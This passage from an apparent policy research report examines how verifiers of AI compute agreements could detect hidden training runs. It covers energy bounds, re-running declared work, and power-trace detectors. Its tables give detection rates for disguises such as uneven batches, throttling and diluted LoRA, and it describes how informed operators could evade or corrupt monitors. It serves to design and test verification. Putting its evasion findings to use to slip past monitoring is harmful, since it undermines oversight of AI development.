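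The amount of computation that could be hidden also depends on the kind of declared work. Large matrix multiplications keep the arithmetic units busy, so memory arrangement changed their energy use by only 4 percent. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in work limited by memory speed, such as generating tokens. Karfakis and colleagues found that with small batches, an A100 generating tokens can execute up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the answers need, because it processes fixed-size blocks and fills the empty places with zeros. For a declared inference service, the energy per useful operation could therefore vary by much more than a factor of two. The capacity cap would still keep β below 2, or below 1 for hidden work in 16-bit numbers.

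Measuring a building instead of one chip adds uncertainty. The measurements came from the chip's own energy counter, but a verifier would use an external meter, which also registers power lost in conversion and, at a facility, power used for cooling. Both would widen the range of background power.

The bound also does not account for how power changes over time. The cadence tracker of Kimpson and colleagues uses that information, so it could still detect a training run that fits within the energy limit.

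### Re-running the declared work

A verifier can lower the bound by re-running part of the declared work on its own chips. Baker and colleagues describe a method for each type of job. For training, the verifier picks random pairs of consecutive saved copies of the weights and repeats the steps between them. For inference, it re-runs a random sample of prompts, and for a physical simulation, it recomputes the steps between two saved states. The re-running would happen in a small cluster that both sides trust to keep the operator's models and data secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a facility "a tall order".

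The bound on hidden compute holds only if the declared work actually ran, which re-running it would confirm. If some of that work never ran, all the energy attributed to it could have gone to hidden work. The traffic fingerprints proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would help, because the re-run must reproduce data whose fingerprints were recorded at the time.

Small numerical differences are a problem here, as they are in the traffic check, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that they can arise even on the same hardware. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this for inference by giving a trusted copy of the model the same random seed and comparing the tokens. Within 300 tokens, the test distinguished almost perfectly between the declared model and a version compressed to 4-bit numbers.

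A match still does not show how much computation took place. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could claim to have run a job more times than it did, or submit code containing useless computations that it never ran. They propose checking for duplicate claims and inspecting the code, and expect the useless computations to be harder to catch.

Re-running would also let the verifier measure how much energy the declared work uses with the operator's actual values. The remaining uncertainty would come from differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Measured energy use agreed to within 2 to 3 percent across four A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation. Replacing the range of 1.10 to 2.19 with this gap reduces the energy cap to 0.10h + 0.26, and β to 0.34. For chips from different manufacturers, they suppose the gap might be 0.2 picojoules,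 which would give a β of about 0.54.

This improvement requires the verifier to know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, which no verifier can yet do. Otherwise, the re-run could take place at a different voltage and give the wrong energy figure. β then stays at about 1, and re-running hardly improves the energy check. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three solutions: chips that report their clock speed in a form nobody can forge, a rule that fixes the speed, or an antenna beside the rack that detects it. They consider none of these deployable today.

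A tighter bound also makes honest operators more likely to exceed the energy limit. The verifier lowers β by lowering the highest energy reading it will accept. If it assumes a gap of 0.05 picojoules and the real gap is 0.2, an honest run could exceed the limit because its chips are less efficient than the verifier's.

### Assumptions about hidden work and background power

The remaining reductions come from assumptions about what the operator is doing. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. For a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text in mostly 8-bit arithmetic. The two versions they tested used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At about five times the energy per hidden operation, the same spare energy supports about a fifth as many operations, and β falls to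 0.071.

Kimpson and colleagues stress that this is a case study and that other useful work might use less energy. Training may well use less. They ran the layer without a backward pass, as in inference, and its energy use was higher than the 2.19 picojoules of the most energy-intensive 16-bit matrix multiplication. Without its share of background power, that multiplication would use roughly 1.8 picojoules. If hidden 16-bit training used the same amount, β would be about 0.10 instead of 0.071.

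The last reduction concerns background power. The lowest readings came from a cold chip that had not started work. A chip that is busy throughout cannot be in that state, so Kimpson and colleagues leave those readings out. This narrows the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and gives a β of 0.059. Background power still accounts for about 70 percent of that figure. Measuring background power directly with a trusted sensor would reduce β to 0.030.

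| Check or assumption added | What changes | Can a verifier rely on it now? | β | Machines needed to hide one machine's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meter, with the declared format confirmed | starting point | only if it can confirm the declared work | 1.16 | at least 0.9 |
| declared work re-run at a known clock speed | uncertainty in declared cost falls to 0.05 pJ | no, the clock speed is unknown | 0.34 | at least 2.9 |
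| hidden work resembles the tested model layer | hidden cost rises to 2.53 pJ | no, this is an assumption | 0.071 | at least 14 |
| chip is busy throughout | background uncertainty falls to 31.3 W | plausible, but also an assumption | 0.059 | at least 17 |

The conditions for each row also apply to every row below it, so a verifier who cannot learn the clock speed cannot use any of the three lower figures.

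### From the bound to a number of machines

The last column of the table, 1/β, is the minimum number of machines an operator needs to hide one full machine's worth of work. If one machine can hide at most β of its capacity, N machines can hide at most N × β, so N must be at least 1/β. β is an upper bound, so if the true maximum is lower, the operator needs more machines than the table shows.

The demonstrated figure of 0.41 means that about 2.4 machines would be enough to hide one machine's worth of the work in that test. A verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number format therefore cannot claim that hiding such work always takes more machines than that.

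Kimpson and colleagues derived the bound for one chip, so multiplying it by N is an extrapolation. They leave open how to extend it to many machines that share power and cooling, where the operator can choose how to spread declared work across different chips and number formats.

One machine's worth of computation here means its peak capacity, but training normally reaches only about 40 percent of that peak, so hiding the work of one ordinary training machine takes about 0.4/β machines. If the A100 bounds held for H100s, hiding the 29-day run on 10,000 chips would take at least 12,000 chips at a β of 0.34, and about 68,000 at 0.059. Any operations that the chips repeat to save memory would add to these numbers. At a β of 1.16, the minimum is below the 10,000 chips that the honest run uses, so the energy check would require no extra chips.

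The additional chips are not necessarily wasted, because they can keep doing declared work for paying customers. The bound therefore restricts small operators far more than large ones. Even at a β of 0.059, energy readings from 200,000 H100s could not rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations completed in about ten days. With 1,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would take at least 198 days, compared with 29 days undisguised.

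## Weighing overhead against detection over a whole run

An operator weighs the overhead of a disguise and the risk of detection together, so a verifier needs a way to combine them. Cankaya uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for an adversary who will cheat only if it can still look honest. Such an adversary holds back when the probability of detection, multiplied by the cost of discovery, exceeds the expected gain. Overhead reduces the gain. Let D be the probability that the verifier detects the run at any point, K the cost of discovery, G the gain from an undisguised run, and X everything the disguise costs, including delay. The operator then holds back if

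D × K > G − X

Suppose the run is worth G = 100 to the operator and the disguise costs X = 10. Deterring the operator then takes a penalty of about 103 if the probability of detection, D, is 0.87, and more than 333 if D is 0.27. Overhead alone deters the operator only when X is at least as large as G.

D should count only alarms that lead to a finding. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if an operator can plausibly blame anomalies on malfunctions. If operators explained away half of the alarms this way, a D of 0.87 would fall to about 0.44, and the penalty would have to double to compensate.

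### A procedure for the comparison

1. Choose the honest run that the operator would otherwise have carried out, and convert the cost of each disguise into the combined multiplier.
2. Estimate the largest multiplier the operator could accept, given how long it can wait and how many chips it can add.
3. Strike out the disguises above that limit, but keep those whose cost nobody has measured.
4. For each remaining disguise, estimate the probability of detection over the whole run, at a false-alarm rate that inspectors can handle.
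5. Use the lowest of these probabilities as D.

The second step can change the result completely. Under Rahman's limit of about 137 days for a run worth starting, the 29-day run on 10,000 chips could take up to 4.7 times as long, but the 92-day run on 2,000 H100s could take only 1.5 times as long. If an agreement slowed progress enough to raise the limit to two years, these multipliers would rise to about 25 and 8.

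### The measured disguises side by side

A dash marks a missing figure. The detection rates are for disguises the detector had not been trained on, although Gargiulo and Kulp designed their added rule after studying diluted LoRA.

| Disguise | Multiplier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Observation | Sensor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| split optimizer update | 1.4–2.3 | 100% | — | 5 seconds | board probe | Gargiulo and Kulp, one H200 |
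| throttling | 1.6–1.7 | 100% | — | 5 seconds | board probe | same |
| dilution with decoy inference | 1.9–2.3 | 99–100% | — | 5 seconds | board probe | same |
| diluted LoRA | 1.5–3.3 | 48–88% | — | 5 seconds | board probe | same |
| diluted LoRA, with the added rule | 1.5–3.3 | 98–100% | 2.5 points higher than without the rule | 5 seconds | board probe | same |
| five classes, including training beside inference | — | 99.9–100% | 0.1–0.6% | 5 seconds | board probe | Kimpson, one H200 |
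| 14 single-chip families | — | 59–100% | 3.06% | 30 seconds | on-chip counters | Rahman and Tajdari, real chips |
| four multi-chip families | — | 99.6–100% | 3.06% | 30 seconds | on-chip counters | same |
| two families from informed attackers | — | 43–87% | 3.06% | 30 seconds | on-chip counters | same |
| irregular pauses | 2.6 | 76% | 1% | 5 minutes | facility meter | Kimpson and colleagues, simulated power, cost from one A100 |
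| more irregular pauses | 4.8 | 88% | 1% | 5 minutes | facility meter | same |
| drifting cadence | 4.6 in one case | at least 97% | 1% | 5 minutes | facility meter | same |
| uneven batches, larger on average | 3.7 | 45% | 1% | 5 minutes | facility meter | same |
| uneven batches, usual average | 1.9 | 27% | 1% | 5 minutes | facility meter | same |
| five other changes to timing, power or load | — | 100% | 1% | 5 minutes | facility meter | simulated power only |
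| batteries between chips and meter | about 1 | — | — | — | facility meter | prototype built for the grid |
| forward-only training from scratch | about 180 | — | — | — | — | one small model |

The false-alarm rates differ more than they appear to because the observations differ in length. A rate of 1 percent of five-minute windows means about three false alarms a day for a whole building. A rate of 0.6 percent of five-second windows means about 104 a day for a single chip, before the verifier combines windows. The 3.06 percent rate for on-chip counters comes from a separate test on the whole collection of workloads.

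Kimpson's combined alarm did much better, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It ran inference for only 28 minutes, with no false alarms. That is still consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour during inference, or about 150 a day per chip.

As with the board probe, disguises with higher overhead did not reliably hide training better from the facility meter. Uneven batches with the usual average had both the lowest measured multiplier and the lowest detection rate, so an operator facing only that meter would have no reason to choose a disguise with more overhead.

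The concealment an operator gets for a given overhead also depends on the detector, because a disguise has to remove the feature that the detector looks for. The irregular pauses with a multiplier of 2.6 hid 88 percent of windows from tests that look for a fixed frequency, but only 24 percent from the tracker. The overhead depends mainly on how much work a disguise adds or wastes. Kimpson and colleagues point out that all four of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises insert or substitute work, which is why their overhead is high. Uneven batches only rearrange work that the run needs anyway.

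### The worst case among affordable disguises

The tracker caught at least 95 percent of windows in 43 of the 46 cases that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, so its average detection rate across all 46 is at least 93 percent. That rate would apply if operators chose their disguises at random, but an operator who chose the best of the 46 would face a detection rate of 45 percent. The researchers separately tested uneven batches with the usual average, and an operator who used those would face a rate of 27 percent.

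Adding easily detected disguises to a study raises its average detection rate without making any operator easier to catch. The lowest detection rate among the disguises tested can only stay the same or fall as researchers try more of them, so a verifier should treat it as an upper limit on the rate a determined operator would face.

For the 29-day run, a limit of 4.7 removes only forward-only training and the more irregular pauses. Among the remaining disguises, the lowest detection rates are 27 percent per window for the facility meter, 48 percent for the board probe without its added rule, and 43 percent for on-chip counters. For the 92-day run, a limit of 1.5 removes every disguise with a known multiplier except batteries and the split optimizer update at its lowest overhead, which the board probe always caught. This leaves the verifier far fewer disguises to detect, unless the operator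 can add chips.

The missing entries matter more than most of the figures, because the cheapest disguise in the table, batteries, has no detection rate.

### From five minutes to a day

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so Kimpson and colleagues also simulated whole days. They generated 200 runs for each form of uneven batches, with training running throughout, and divided each day into 288 windows. The cadence and the other jobs in the building stayed the same all day, apart from small fluctuations.

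Their running test works like a gambler who bets against the claim that the facility is honest. The gambler starts with one dollar. After each window, the verifier compares the tracker's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated honest windows and calculates p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

1 / (2√p)

A score that only 1 percent of honest windows reach (p = 0.01) multiplies the money by 5, while a middling score (p = 0.5) multiplies it by 0.71. If the facility is honest, all values of p are about equally likely and the multiplier averages one, so the game is fair. The verifier raises the alarm when the money reaches $1,000. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching that amount. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 0.1 percent per run, even though the verifier checks after every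 window and can stop at any time.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes the general theory of such tests. The limit on the gambler's chances is called Ville's inequality. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that a theorem "is never more than mathematics" and cannot authorize a practice. The guarantee holds here only if real honest windows resemble the simulated ones and vary independently of each other. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days, which is consistent with the intended rate. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms in a real building could be more correlated.

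| Share of runs flagged within | 1 hour | 3 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uneven batches, larger on average | 68% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| uneven batches, usual average | 44% | — | 75% | 87% |

The tracker detected 87 percent of whole runs, compared with 27 percent of single windows, but it would have detected more if each window had an independent chance of being flagged. At an independent 27 percent per window, it would flag about 78 windows a day, compared with three at an honest facility, and almost no run would escape detection.

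The reason is that some runs are hard to detect throughout. In an extreme case, a tracker might flag 27 out of 100 runs in every window and the other 73 in none, so its detection rate would be 27 percent both per window and after a day. The simulated runs fall between this extreme and full independence between windows. For 15 of the 200 runs, the tracker flagged at most 2 percent of windows, barely more than the one percent it flags by mistake. For 25 of the runs that went undetected all day, the gambler's money did not grow on average, so this test would not flag them however long it ran.

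A run's visibility depended strongly on its cadence, which the simulation drew at random. The 13 percent is therefore an average over cadences, and an operator who could choose the cadence would probably escape detection more often.

Longer observation can make the running test less sensitive. Although the game is fair on average, the gambler loses a little in most windows and makes up for it with rare large wins. Against an honest facility, the money typically shrinks by about 18 percent per window, which leaves about 10⁻²⁴ dollars after a day. If training began on the second day, the gambler would have to win back that loss first. The most blatant training would trigger the alarm after about an hour and a half instead of ten minutes, and a fainter signal might take far longer. A verifier can restart the test every day, but each restart adds another 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. With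 500 facilities, that would mean about one false alarm every two days.

A longer run more reliably hurts the operator when inspectors sample chips. In Shavit's scheme, using fewer chips for longer raises the chance of escape by less than 5 percent, because inspectors sample each chip more often. Overhead also increases total chip-days. If inspections would catch a run with no overhead 90 percent of the time, a run with an overhead multiplier of 1.93 would have about a 0.1^1.93, or 1.2 percent, chance of escape. This assumes that the saved copies of the chips' memory reveal the training equally well in both runs.

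### Whether disguise is uneconomic at frontier scale

Rahman and Tajdari claim that dilution and idle time are not worthwhile at frontier scale, but they give no calculation. Kimpson and colleagues similarly claim that hiding training adds a lot of overhead. They have measurements, but only from a small model and only for the disguises they tried.

Whether the claim holds depends on the size of the run. The 29-day run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 289,000 chip-days, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. An overhead multiplier of 1.93 would add $13 million, and one of 3.67 would add $37 million. Neither sum would deter a company the size of Anthropic, which spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

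At 10²⁷ operations, the claim is much more convincing. An undisguised run would need about 211,000 chips to finish within Rahman's 137 days. A disguised run would need 408,000 with a multiplier of 1.93, or 775,000 with a multiplier of 3.67. Few operators have that many chips, and buying several hundred thousand more would be hard to conceal. Overhead is a much weaker obstacle when the threshold is low. Some proposed bans start at 10²⁴ operations, and a run of that size takes about three days on 10,000 chips, so the operator could accept a multiplier of about 47 and still finish within 137 days.

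### Whether costs add up across layers of monitoring

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that an operator who faces monitors on the chip, in the cluster and at the facility must evade all of them at once, so the overheads add up. Their evidence is that some disguises drew extra power elsewhere in a desktop computer, which a wall meter could register. Nobody appears to have tested the same disguised run against two monitors and measured both the total overhead and the joint detection rate.

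Overhead accumulates only if each monitor forces the operator to make a different change. Two independent changes with overhead multipliers of 1.5 and 2 would give a total multiplier of 3. If the second change were enough to evade both monitors, the total would stay at 2.

The combined detection rate of two monitors is similarly uncertain, because it depends on whether their errors coincide. Suppose each monitor catches 90 percent of disguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and their errors are independent. If either can raise the alarm, they catch 99 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent. If both must agree, they catch 81 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. Real errors may well coincide. Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect for both the on-chip counters and the board probe, so the two sensors might miss the same runs.

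Sensors that detect different traces should complement each other better. Uneven batches obscure the rhythm that a facility meter measures, but the chips still perform ordinary optimizer updates, which a board probe can detect. Probes on a sample of chips might therefore catch many of the runs that the tracker misses, although this is untested.

Some layers help only under certain conditions. In the energy study by Kimpson and colleagues, re-running the declared work hardly tightened the bound unless the verifier knew the chips' clock speed. A verifier should therefore test the layers it plans to combine before relying on their combined effect.

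### Whether an operator who knows the detector defeats it

The best evidence for this claim is that Rahman and Tajdari's informed attackers still had some success after the detector was retrained, though less than before. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether further retraining would keep improving the detector or whether an operator with access to it could always evade it. They also leave open how much training speed the operator would lose.

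They compare this situation to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. But secrecy is a weak defence. Rahman and Tajdari release their classifier and invite others to attack it, and under a treaty each side would probably insist on examining the monitoring equipment. Cankaya adds that attackers can rehearse in secret on replicas and use only the methods that prove reliable. A verifier could more easily keep details secret if they change often, such as which chips carry a probe or which examples went into the latest retraining.

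Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knows the tracker, its threshold and the meter, and the tracker still caught most of the disguises. But they tested a fixed set of disguises and did not let an operator search for better ones. Their second form of uneven batches had lower overhead than the first and was harder to detect, and a longer search might find an even better one.

Retraining the detector helps most when the readings still contain a signal that it missed. Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule picked up such a signal for diluted LoRA. Retraining helps much less when the disguise weakens the signal, as uneven batches do.

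Kimpson's monitor learns only from declared work, so its designers need not anticipate disguises, but its safety margin is small. In the hidden run that was hardest to detect, the lowest window score was 0.658, just above the alarm threshold of 0.629, and Kimpson did not test an operator who tuned the disguise against the monitor. Very little training is also needed to corrupt the recordings of declared work. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold hid that run completely. The monitor still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training, so testing it on ordinary training would not have revealed the problem.

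Cankaya describes how a verifier who keeps old records can examine them again with better software, so even an operator who knows today's detector must also anticipate future ones. Late discovery does not undo the training, but the operator can never be sure of having escaped the penalty. A facility meter's records are easy to keep, since a year of readings at two per second takes up about 250 megabytes. A board probe like Kimpson's produces about 35 gigabytes a day for each chip, so the verifier would have to keep only samples or summaries.
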